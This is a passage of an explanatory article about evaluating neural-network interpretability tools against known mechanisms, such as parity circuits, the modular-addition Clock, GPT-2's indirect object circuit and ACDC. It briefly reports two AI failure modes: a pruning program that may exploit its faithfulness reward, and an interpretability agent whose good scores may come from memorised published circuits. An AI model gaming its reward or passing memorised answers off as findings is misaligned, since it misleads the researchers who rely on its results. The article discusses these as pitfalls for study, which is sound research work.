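# Known algorithms as ground truth for evaluating interpretability methods in neural networks

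## What "ground truth" can mean for a trained network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the network gives the right outputs on a set of examples. The trained network often works well, but the people who trained it usually can't say how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal steps turn the network's inputs into its outputs. They have built many tools for this, and an obvious way to test one is to run it on a network whose algorithm they already know and see whether it recovers that algorithm.

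The known algorithm serves as ground truth, the correct answer against which machine-learning researchers score other answers. For a photo of a cat, the ground truth is the label "cat", which anyone can check by looking. For the inner workings of a trained network, it is much less clear what the correct answer is, how anyone would know it, or whether there is only one.

### Circuits, and how researchers test them

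Suppose a small network computes the parity of three bits a, b and c, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and 0 otherwise. One component computes t, the exclusive-or of a and b, which is 1 when the two differ and 0 when they agree. A second component outputs the exclusive-or of t and c. Training has also left a third component that copies a and affects nothing.

Researchers treat a network like this as a graph, with components as nodes and the connections that carry values between them as edges. In a language model, the nodes might be attention heads, which move information between words, or whole blocks of neurons. A circuit is a subset of the components and connections that is said to carry out a task. Here, the circuit is the two exclusive-or components and their connections, without the spare.

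A researcher can test whether the output depends on t with activation patching, which replaces an internal value with one from another input. The researcher runs the network on 100, where t is 1, and saves that value. They then run it on 000, where t and the output are both 0, and overwrite t with the saved 1. The output changes to 1, so it depends on t.

Ablation removes a component's contribution altogether, and there are three common ways to do it.

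- Zero ablation sets t to 0. The network then simply outputs c, which is correct on four of the eight inputs. But 0 isn't an absence of information here; it is the value that means "a and b agree".
- Mean ablation sets t to its average over the inputs, 0.5. No real input ever produces that value, so what the last component does with it depends on details of the weights about which the algorithm is silent.
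- Resampling ablation gives t the value it has on some other input, picked at random. That value is always a legitimate one, and it is wrong half the time.

Faithfulness measures how closely a circuit reproduces the full network's output when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In the toy network, only the spare component lies outside the circuit, so the circuit is perfectly faithful. A circuit is minimal if removing any part of it would reduce its faithfulness. Adding the spare component would leave the circuit just as faithful but no longer minimal.

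A circuit found in a real network typically explains only 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Researchers also use the word "faithful" differently, and many apply it to a circuit only if removing the circuit also destroys the behaviour. Faithfulness scores can mislead too. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made controlled edits to circuits previously identified in language models, and to benchmark circuits with known mechanisms, to create rival candidates of equal size. The candidate that reproduced the model's behaviour less well sometimes scored higher on faithfulness. The researchers attribute this to ablation changing the conditions in which the remaining components operate, much as a t of 0.5 does in the toy network.

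### Same outputs, different steps

Parity is an input-output rule, meaning that it fixes the output for each input. A mechanism is the set of internal steps a network uses to compute the output from the input, and a single rule can have several mechanisms. For example, a network could compute the parity of three bits by chaining exclusive-ors, or by adding all three bits in one step to get a sum s between 0 and 3 and then testing whether s is odd.

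| Input (abc) | Chain: t | Chain: output | Count: s | Count: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 111 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The outputs agree in every row, but the intermediate values don't. Relabelling can't make them match, because inputs 001 and 010 have the same s but different t, and inputs 000 and 110 have the same t but different s.

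The two mechanisms give the same output on all eight possible inputs, so behavioural tests cannot separate them, but intervening on their internal values can. In an interchange intervention, a researcher matches a value in a candidate algorithm to a place in the network. The researcher then runs both on one input, but replaces the matched value in each with the value it took on a different input. Interchange intervention accuracy is how often the algorithm and the network still give the same output as each other.

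Suppose the network counts, but the researcher believes it chains and therefore matches t to the component that holds s. The researcher then inserts that component's value from input 010 into the run on 001. The chain now has t = 1 and c = 1 and gives 0, but the network has s = 1 and gives 1. Over all 64 ordered pairs of inputs, the two agree exactly when both inputs have the same third bit, which happens in 32 pairs. The chain hypothesis therefore has an interchange intervention accuracy of 50%, which is chance level, even though it correctly predicts the network's output on every input.

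Suppose the counting network adds the bits one at a time, first a + b and then c. The partial sum is 0, 1 or 2, and it is odd exactly when t is 1. If we match t to the partial sum, the chain's predictions now hold in all 64 cases. Whether this network is counting or chaining depends on the level of description, meaning how much detail an account keeps. It is accurate to call the network a counter in an account that keeps the exact partial sum, and a chain in one that keeps only whether the sum is odd.

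A criterion has identifiability if exactly one explanation satisfies it, which is not the case for matching outputs on eight inputs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two iron filings, one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet reveals the difference. The available interventions similarly limit what a researcher can learn about a network.

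The gap between rule and mechanism also appears outside toy models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied a model that translates plain-language questions into database queries. The model got 93.5% of field names right, but scored only 59% on checks of whether it had reached them by the intended steps. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) cites a similar case, in which models trained on planetary orbits predicted the trajectories accurately, but probes showed that they had not learned Newtonian mechanics. The 59% score should be treated with some caution because it depends on the thresholds chosen for the checks. *Beyond Accuracy* calls for setting these thresholds using control tasks with known mechanisms, which again raises the problem of where a known mechanism comes from.

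### Three things that go by the name

"Ground truth" sometimes means the labelling rule, which generated the correct outputs in the training data. Whoever made the dataset knows this rule exactly. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark, uses a known decision tree as the hidden rule and gives an interpretability tool a good score if it helps someone predict what the model will do. The labelling rule is a sensible reference for predicting behaviour, but it is unreliable for grading claims about internal steps, because the network may have found another way to produce the same labels or may never have learned the rule properly.

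Sometimes "ground truth" means a mechanism that researchers built into the network, as in a compiled network, whose weights come from a program instead of training. This ground truth is unreliable if the construction also allows a second way to compute the answer that the designers overlooked. Even when it describes the network correctly, it can be a poor guide to trained networks.

Sometimes "ground truth" means a mechanism that researchers found in a reverse-engineered network, one trained in the ordinary way and analyzed afterwards. Such a network is a realistic test case, but the mechanism is itself a research finding and may be mistaken or incomplete. The evaluation also risks being circular. If the researchers found the mechanism by patching and ablation, then grading a new patching tool against it partly measures whether the tool gives the same results as similar methods.

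### The planted pattern

Around 2021, researchers studying graph neural networks questioned the use of a labelling rule as an answer key for explanations. These networks take a graph as input, such as a molecule with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and classify the whole graph or each node. An explainer scores the parts of the input by importance, and the highest-scoring parts form the explanation. The usual test, as Tortorella (2025) describes it, uses datasets that come with ground-truth explanations. In the synthetic ones, researchers plant a small pattern, called a motif, that determines the label. They then train a network, run the explainer, and check whether it picks out the motif.

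Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, pointed out that comparing explanations to ground truth can penalize a correct explainer. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes the pitfalls they identified. Suppose motif A marks class 0 and motif B marks class 1. A network can classify every graph correctly without detecting A, by outputting 0 unless it finds evidence of B. An explainer that doesn't highlight A describes this network accurately, but it loses points if both motifs are used as ground truth.

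A network may also need only part of a motif. If the motif is a "house", a square with a triangle on top, and triangles occur nowhere else in the data, detecting the triangle is enough for the right prediction. An explainer that returns just the triangle may then be right but score poorly against the full house. Conversely, a trivial method that returns a node's nearest neighbours can score well by matching the planted motif, even though it has no connection to what the network computes. Finally, if the network has learned the task badly, the explainer gets a lower score because of a fault in the training.

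Faber and colleagues still used planted references, but they designed three synthetic benchmarks meant to avoid these traps. The published code for *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* lists them as infection, community and negative evidence. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) describes the infection benchmark as a single random graph in which the correct explanation for each node is its shortest path to an infected node. *GraphFramEx* (2022), a later comparison of evaluation methods, reports that Faber and colleagues tested five explainers on networks with accuracies from 0.81 to 1.00. At an accuracy of 0.81, nearly one prediction in five is wrong, and there is little reason to assume that the network relied on the planted evidence for those predictions.

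High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the planted pattern. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* scores explainers on the assumption that a well-trained network should follow the predefined explanations. *GNNInterpreter* (2022), however, examined a network with an accuracy of 0.9964 on a dataset of planted motifs. From their method's explanation of one motif, House-X, the researchers guessed that the network might be following a looser rule, and they drew up nine shapes that satisfied it. The network was highly likely to classify all nine as House-X, although only one was the real House-X and the other eight belonged in the class "Others". The test data evidently contained too few of these near-misses to expose the difference between the looser rule and the real motif.

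*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) drew the general conclusion that a planted explanation cannot be used to assess explainers if the network may base its prediction on some other rationale. A more basic problem for studying mechanisms is that these explainers only identify which parts of the input mattered. In the parity task, all three bits matter whether the network runs the chain or the counter, so an explanation of this kind could be correct and still not show which one it runs.

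### No agreed definition

The field has not settled what a correct account of a mechanism has to contain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) observe in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description". Many of them do share the working assumptions that a network's internal values encode meaningful variables, that successive layers combine these variables in circuits, and that the circuits together implement algorithms a person could understand at some level. Barez and colleagues define a mechanism roughly as the organisation of internal values and of the operations on them that together produce a behaviour, but they list it as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth.

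This looseness causes practical problems. Joshi and colleagues complain that "mechanism" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities in different papers, measured under different interventions, which makes the results hard to compare. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), another survey, found no accepted metrics for the faithfulness or completeness of an explanation. Two researchers can therefore run the same tool on the same network and disagree about whether it passed, even if neither made a mistake in the experiment.

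Much of that disagreement is among three views. The first is that a trained network can serve as the reference once researchers have reverse-engineered it thoroughly enough. The second is that only a mechanism somebody built into the network can serve as the reference, because only then do researchers know the mechanism without having to discover it. The third is that a trained network has no single correct mechanism, so a tool that returns a different mechanism from the published one has not necessarily failed.

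## The view that a reverse-engineered network can serve as the reference

Interpretability tools are meant for networks produced by ordinary training, and a reverse-engineered network is one of these. It can have components that hardly matter, several components that do the same job, and calculations spread over hundreds of neurons. A tool that recovers the mechanism despite these complications has passed a test on the kind of network it is meant for. However, the test requires someone to work out the mechanism correctly first.

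Researchers have probably come closest to fully reverse-engineering a network with a small one that adds numbers. They know less about the language models that have also served as references, but those models more closely resemble the ones people use.

### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Modulo 12, 8 + 6 is 2. Adding angles gives the same answer. Each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. Together they make 420°, which points in the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The wrap-around needs no separate step because a full turn leaves the direction unchanged.

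A neural network can store an angle as two numbers, its cosine and its sine, and it can add two angles x and y with the identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

The cosine and sine are −0.5 and −0.87 for 8, and −1 and 0 for 6. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

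To turn the angle back into an answer, the network can score every candidate c by the cosine of the difference between the sum's angle, x + y, and c's angle, z. It can compute this score with a third identity, cos(x + y − z) = cos(x + y) cos z + sin(x + y) sin z. The right answer scores 1, the highest possible value, but its neighbours come close at 0.87 each. A second clock, on which each hour is worth 150° instead of 30°, helps separate them because the right answer still scores 1 there while its neighbours score −0.87.

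| Candidate answer to 8 + 6 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With one clock, the best wrong answer gets 87% of the right answer's score. With two, it gets half.

### The network that learned to do this

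Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this procedure inside a network they had trained to add modulo 113. The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It has one layer, made up of four attention heads followed by a block of 512 neurons. It takes a, b and an equals sign as input and outputs a score, called a logit, for each of the 113 possible answers.

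The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. At first it memorised the training pairs, so it was perfect on those and poor on all others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. This late jump is the "grokking" of the title. Nothing in the set-up suggested angles or trigonometry.

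The finished network works in four steps.

1. The embedding, a table of weights that turns each input number n into a vector, supplies cos(wn) and sin(wn) for several speeds w. Each speed is 2πk/113 for some whole number k, the frequency, so that the hand goes round exactly k times as n runs from 0 to 113.
2. The attention heads and the neurons multiply waves in a by waves in b, which yields the products that the identities need, such as cos(wa)cos(wb).
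3. The output weights combine these products into cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)), and then into cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate c.
4. The network adds up these cosines over its frequencies, each with its own weight α. The logit for c is therefore roughly the sum of α cos(w(a + b − c)).

In the network they studied most closely, the frequencies are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The network needs several frequencies for the same reason the 12-hour clock does, but the need is greater. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer, but at frequency 35 it scores −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores 0.994 and 0.961 at these two frequencies, but its score at frequency 52 is negative.

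Nanda and colleagues called the procedure Fourier multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the name now in common use, the Clock, to 2023 work by Zhong and colleagues, which also described a rival algorithm for the same task, the Pizza.

### Evidence that the network runs the Clock

Some of the evidence comes from reading the weights without running the network. The embedding could contain waves at any of 56 frequencies, but only six have an appreciable size, and the later parts of the network make significant use of only five. The weights that lead from the neurons to the logits form a table of 113 by 512 numbers. On the Clock account, this table should consist of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine in c for each of the five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the table from those patterns, the remainder was less than 0.55% of the size of the original.

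Each of the ten patterns has a matching direction in the space of neuron values, and the network computes its output from the values along these directions. If the account is right, those values should follow the trigonometric identities. The identity for cos(w(a + b)) requires two products with equal and opposite coefficients, and at frequency 14 the measured coefficients are 44.6 and −43.6. Along each of the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. For 433 of the 512 individual neurons, a simple formula in waves of a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variance. The sum of five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the output logits.

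Nanda and colleagues then replaced parts of the network with what the Clock account predicts, or removed parts that would be superfluous if the account were right. They measured the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 tidy neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the waves in a + b in the neurons' values | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
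| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' values | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.7, so without the ten directions this one does worse than guessing. The improvements are stronger evidence, because ablation usually does some damage just by putting the network into an unfamiliar state. When the researchers deleted everything unnecessary under their account, the network got better at the task, presumably because they had removed mostly noise and leftovers from memorising.

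They repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four ran the Clock, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. Removing those frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11.

The account is incomplete. It gives no simple formula for 79 of the neurons. Two of the attention heads multiply waves, as step 2 requires, but the other two seem only to make them larger, and the researchers' explanation for that is speculative. The researchers also ignore a connection that carries information around the block of neurons. Cutting it leaves accuracy unchanged but triples or quadruples the loss, which was very small to begin with.

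### What a correct tool should return on this network

This network is a poor test for a tool that selects components, because it has only four heads and one block of neurons and performs badly without them. Setting the heads' output to zero raises the loss to 24.3. Such a tool can show its quality only through small omissions, such as dropping the connection around the neurons and the equals sign's attention to itself, which is between 0.1% and 0.4% of the total.

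A tool that looks for meaningful directions has much more to get right. It should return the ten directions, and it should not list the embedding's sixth frequency as one that the network relies on. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) ran this kind of test, scoring a new method by how well the directions it found lined up with what the paper calls "ground-truth Fourier features". The correct features differed between the two networks in the study. A simpler network without attention learned waves at all intermediate frequencies, while a one-layer transformer learned a few frequencies that depended on its random initialization. Anyone who uses the Clock as a reference therefore has to identify the frequencies separately for each network.

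A tool that proposes a whole algorithm should identify the addition of angles, and its proposal should pass a test by interchange intervention. Suppose a researcher saves the values along the ten directions while the network computes 50 + 20, then inserts them while it computes 3 + 4. If those directions encode the sum, the network should output 70.

The network's training history allows a further check that its behaviour alone could not provide. Nanda and colleagues found that the Clock forms gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen pairs is still low. They found that this accuracy jumps later, when training removes the memorised answers. A tool run shortly before the jump should therefore find most of the Clock, even though the network still does poorly on unseen pairs.

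The known algorithm can serve as a reference only down to some level of detail. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) used the Clock as "a precise reference" for studying how an internal component of the circuit stretches and distorts the space it acts on. It concluded that knowing the algorithm does not fully determine these distortions, and that researchers have to measure them separately. A tool's claims about them therefore could not be checked against the Clock.

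### The indirect object circuit

Nanda and colleagues could check nearly every weight that mattered, but nobody can do this in a language model, so researchers pick one narrow behaviour and look for the parts responsible for it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known result, a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads in 12 layers.

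The task is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small assigns a higher probability to the right name than to the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 attention heads in seven classes carry out this procedure.

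| Class of head | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", look back to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat and where it stood before |
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Induction | Use that copied information to produce the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
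| Name mover | Look at the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Do the reverse, lowering the score of the name they look at |
| Backup name mover | Take over the copying if the name movers are knocked out |

They worked backwards from the output with path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes what one component sends along chosen connections and leaves its other connections alone. They took the replacement values from sentences of the same form with three unrelated names, where no name repeats and so the task has no answer. Changing what heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer and number) sent directly to the output caused the largest drops in the score of the right name relative to the wrong one. The researchers called these heads name movers. They then searched for heads that influenced the name movers, found the four S-inhibition heads, and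 continued back through earlier layers in the same way.

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the gap between the two names' scores shrank by only 5%, because backup heads unexpectedly took over.

With every head outside the circuit set to an average value, the circuit reproduces 87% of the gap between the two names' scores. The paper reports that the circuit did less well on the hardest test of completeness.

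### ACDC

A circuit like this takes a team a long time to find. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) noticed that several such studies had followed the same routine. The researchers chose a behaviour and a way to measure it, decided how finely to divide the network, and then used patching to remove the parts the behaviour did not need. Conmy and colleagues automated the patching with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery).

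1. The user divides the network into components joined by edges, which gives about 32,000 edges for GPT-2 small. They supply prompts that elicit the behaviour and corrupted prompts that don't, and they set a threshold.
2. ACDC runs the network on the corrupted prompts and saves every internal value.
3. Starting at the output, it takes the edges that lead into it one at a time. It replaces what the edge carries with the saved value from the corrupted prompt and runs the network again.
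4. It compares the resulting output probabilities with those of the full network, using the KL divergence, a measure that is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. If cutting the edge raises the divergence by less than the threshold, the edge stays cut. Otherwise ACDC restores it.
5. It moves back to the next component and repeats the process until it reaches the input. The edges that remain are the circuit.

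ACDC produces smaller circuits at higher thresholds, but in the parity network described earlier, it would cut the edge from the spare component at any threshold because nothing depends on that component.

ACDC is known to miss redundant parts. Suppose a component outputs 1 if either of two inputs is 1, and both are. Cutting the first edge doesn't change the output, so ACDC discards it. The output then depends entirely on the second edge, so ACDC keeps that one. The resulting circuit has one input where the network has two. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a toy network they built. The two older methods they tested for comparison also failed to find both inputs cleanly.

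### Published circuits as the answer key

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on five tasks for which someone had already published a circuit or written the program. Three of the tasks use trained language models, and one of these is indirect object identification. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the docstring task, a four-layer model fills in the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The other two tasks use compiled networks, one that reverses a list and one that computes what proportion of the items so far are the letter x.

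Turning a published circuit into an answer key took some judgement. Wang and colleagues had named heads and described how classes of heads interact, but ACDC returns edges. Conmy and colleagues connected every head in one class with every head in the class it feeds, and added the connections to the blocks of neurons, for a total of 1,041 edges. For greater-than, they left out many early connections that would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit, and ended with 262 edges. The docstring key has the 37 edges that Heimersheim and Janiak, who discovered the circuit, had thought most important but had lacked the software to test. The keys for the compiled programs have 10 and 15 edges.

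Each edge in the network is then either in the key or not, and ACDC's output can be read as a yes-or-no answer for each edge. The true-positive rate is the share of the key's edges that ACDC finds. The false-positive rate is the share of all other edges that it wrongly includes. Both rise as the threshold falls. Plotting one against the other over many thresholds gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarizes it in one number. A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5. Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the points they had measured, so a score somewhat below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean that a method was worse than chance.

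ACDC's best-known result is a single run on the greater-than task. It kept 68 of the 32,000 edges and found all five of the published circuit's component types. All 68 edges are in that circuit, so the false-positive rate is zero, which is impressive when more than 99% of the edges are outside the circuit. The true-positive rate is less impressive, because 68 of the circuit's 262 edges is only 26%. This score can't show whether ACDC missed three quarters of the mechanism or the published circuit is padded, since connecting whole groups of components to one another will include some edges that carry very little.

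The AUC table compares ACDC with two earlier methods that Conmy and colleagues adapted. Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep. Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The table gives scores for edges, using values from corrupted prompts as replacements.

| Task | Measure used in the search | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
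|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | KL divergence | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Greater-than | KL divergence | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Indirect object | KL divergence | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Docstring | Task's own | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Greater-than | Task's own | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Indirect object | Task's own | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Compiled: proportion | Task's own | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
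| Compiled: reverse | Task's own | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

When the search minimises KL divergence, ACDC ranks first on all three language tasks. When it uses the measure from the original study instead, such as the difference between two names' scores, ACDC ranks last on two of them. Errors in the answer keys can't explain all the low scores, because ACDC's lowest score in the table is on a compiled program, whose answer key is certain. With zeros as replacements, ACDC recovers both compiled programs perfectly. An AUC of this kind measures a tool together with its settings, and a reader who saw only the top three rows would overrate ACDC.

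ACDC also missed a whole class of heads, the negative name movers, in one run on indirect object identification, though all nine heads it returned belong to the published circuit. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, so a search designed to preserve good performance tends to drop them. At a much lower threshold, ACDC found them, along with heads that Wang and colleagues had not mentioned.

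Conmy and colleagues acknowledged that the circuits they used as ground truth were "not 100% reliable", which limited what their experiments could show. People had assembled these circuits, often while reporting gaps in their own understanding, and the circuits probably included unnecessary edges and lacked some important ones.

Partly for this reason, Conmy and colleagues added tests that need no answer key. One tests whether a tool finds circuits where none exist. They took trained networks and shuffled the weights inside each attention layer, along with the biases of the neurons. The shuffled networks keep many of the statistical properties of the originals but can no longer do the task. Each tool then searched the shuffled network for a subset of edges that reproduced the original network's output, which a sound tool should fail to find. On a task that involves continuing repeated sequences,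 all the methods came much closer to the original output with the trained network than with the shuffled one. But head importance scoring and subnetwork probing had some success on the shuffled network too when they used zeros as replacements, and subnetwork probing did so to a lesser extent with corrupted prompts. Conmy and colleagues interpreted this as evidence that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. The test can expose a tool with this flaw, but it can't show that the circuits a tool finds in the trained network are correct.

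### The argument from independent discovery

Khadka (2026) makes a recent version of the case for published circuits in *MechRL*. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a program that prunes GPT-2 small. At each step the program either removes some edges or stops, and it receives a reward for making the circuit smaller as long as faithfulness stays above a target. Khadka trained it on variants of the indirect object, greater-than and docstring tasks, then froze it and applied it to seven behaviours not used in training.

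A program trained like this may learn to exploit its reward by finding sets of edges that score well on faithfulness but have little to do with how the model normally produces the behaviour. Khadka checks for this by comparing the program's circuits with published ones. People found the published circuits without optimising this reward, so a program that was merely exploiting it would not be expected to arrive at the same components. Six of the seven new behaviours had published components to compare with.

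| Behaviour | Published components recovered | Edges in the program's circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 7 of 7 | 628 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 11 of 12 | 480 |
| Acronyms | 7 of 8 | 491 |
| Simple syllogism | 5 of 5 | 1,175 |
| Opposite syllogism | 9 of 9 | 779 |
| Multiple choice | 3 of 3 | 819 |

That is 42 of 44 components, and random circuits of the same size had a faithfulness of about zero. However, the recovery score counts only hits, regardless of what else the circuit contains. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and neuron blocks, and a circuit with 1,175 edges could touch most of them. ACDC found much smaller circuits for the same behaviours with a faithfulness of at least 0.9, such as one with 108 edges for the simple syllogism. Another method had also cut the 32,000 edges to the 3,000 most promising before Khadka's program started, so that method deserves some of the credit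 for the hits.

Independence can also fail because a tool has already learned the answer. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, built an AI agent on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it the components of six published circuits. The agent designed its own experiments and described what each component did. A second model compared these descriptions with the published ones, and the agent did fairly well. But when the researchers asked Claude about the indirect object circuit without any experiments, it listed heads by layer and number together with their roles, evidently because it had learned the published result in training.

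To see how much this mattered, they replaced increasing amounts of the agent's experimental results with noise. Its performance fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of the data, so it was not working from memory alone. At lower noise levels its performance hardly fell, which could mean either that the agent could still infer the answer from the remaining data or that it remembered the answer. For tools built on language models, a well-known circuit may therefore be a worse reference than an obscure one, because the model may remember it. ACDC can't have this problem because it isn't trained on text.

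### The circularity objection

Khadka's argument treats the published circuits as independent evidence, but the researchers who found them also relied on patching, so the worry about circularity returns. Conmy and colleagues describe ACDC as following the way researchers identify circuits, and Khadka notes that the earlier manual studies used this workflow.

The data also overlap. For the indirect object task, Conmy and colleagues took their corrupted sentences from the three-name dataset that Wang and colleagues had made for their ablations. For the docstring task, they used the corrupted prompts from the original study.

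If patching misses something, the people and the program will both miss it, and the evaluation will count this as agreement. This is likely to happen with redundant components, since patching them one at a time shows little effect. Khadka's argument that people had a different objective is a reason to think the program didn't exploit a quirk of its reward, but it doesn't solve this problem, because the reward and most of the discoveries were based on patching.

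A shared method does not guarantee agreement, since ACDC scored only 0.461 on greater-than. Tools can and do fail these evaluations, though the objection does make a pass less meaningful.

A better reply is to point to evidence that doesn't come from patching. In the modular addition network, the six frequencies in the embedding and the ten patterns in the output table are visible in the weights, and Nanda and colleagues used ablation only as a final check. Theory also provides some support. *Assign and Add* (2026) compared a neuron in a trained transformer with the neuron that a mathematical construction by Gromov predicts for modular addition. The two gave nearly identical values across all pairs of inputs, both following a wave of frequency 11. This is only one neuron in a different network, but the prediction did not rely on patching. When a patching tool recovers the Clock, its result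 therefore matches evidence obtained without patching.

The indirect object circuit has some evidence of this kind, though less. The name movers are supposed to copy whatever name they look at, and Wang and colleagues tested this on the heads' weights. They took the model's representation of a name from an early layer, multiplied it by the matrix that determines what a head writes, and converted the result into scores for possible next words. For all three name movers, the original name was among the top five words more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When they reversed the sign of the matrix, the negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. These figures don't depend on which sentences the researchers used for patching.

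Haklay and colleagues ran a test that covered more of the circuit. They swapped the weights of each pair of heads in the circuit and used the size of the change in the model's output as the distance between the two, since swapping heads that do the same job should hardly change the output. They then used the silhouette score to measure whether heads in the same published class were closer to each other than to heads in other classes. The score runs from −1 to 1, and higher values mean tighter and better separated groups. The classes published by Wang and colleagues scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups of heads. In four other circuits, the published groups scored between 0.02 and 0.17, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18.

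The published groupings are clearly better than chance, although none of these scores is high. The test also considers only heads already in the circuit, so it can support the claim that two heads belong together but cannot detect a head that the original researchers overlooked.

Wang and colleagues listed checks on the weights that they had left out for lack of time. They had not examined whether the weights of the duplicate token heads would detect a repeated name, or whether those of the induction heads support their supposed role. They also left the blocks of neurons largely unexamined, even though the model could not do the task when they knocked out every such block after the first layer. The reference is therefore better supported in some parts than in others. If a new tool left out a name mover, a critic could cite the head's weights as evidence against the tool. If it left out a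 duplicate token head, the critic would have to rely mostly on attention patterns and the original patching experiments.

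## The view that only a mechanism built into the network can serve

A published circuit is a hypothesis, so when an interpretability tool's output conflicts with it, either one could be wrong. Some researchers therefore want to choose a mechanism first and then build a network that implements it, so that the correct mechanism is known before anyone runs a tool.

### The microprocessor

Neuroscientists faced this problem before language model researchers did, because nobody knows how a brain computes. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the standard methods of neuroscience on something that people do understand. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in the Atari games console. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and uses an arithmetic unit to operate on its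 registers, which hold one byte each. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

In one ablation experiment, they disabled a single transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any one of another 186 stopped exactly one game. Those 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts, such as adders, that only one of the games needed while starting up. None is specific to a game, but someone who didn't know the chip might conclude from these results that some transistors are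 specific to Donkey Kong.

The other methods did little better.

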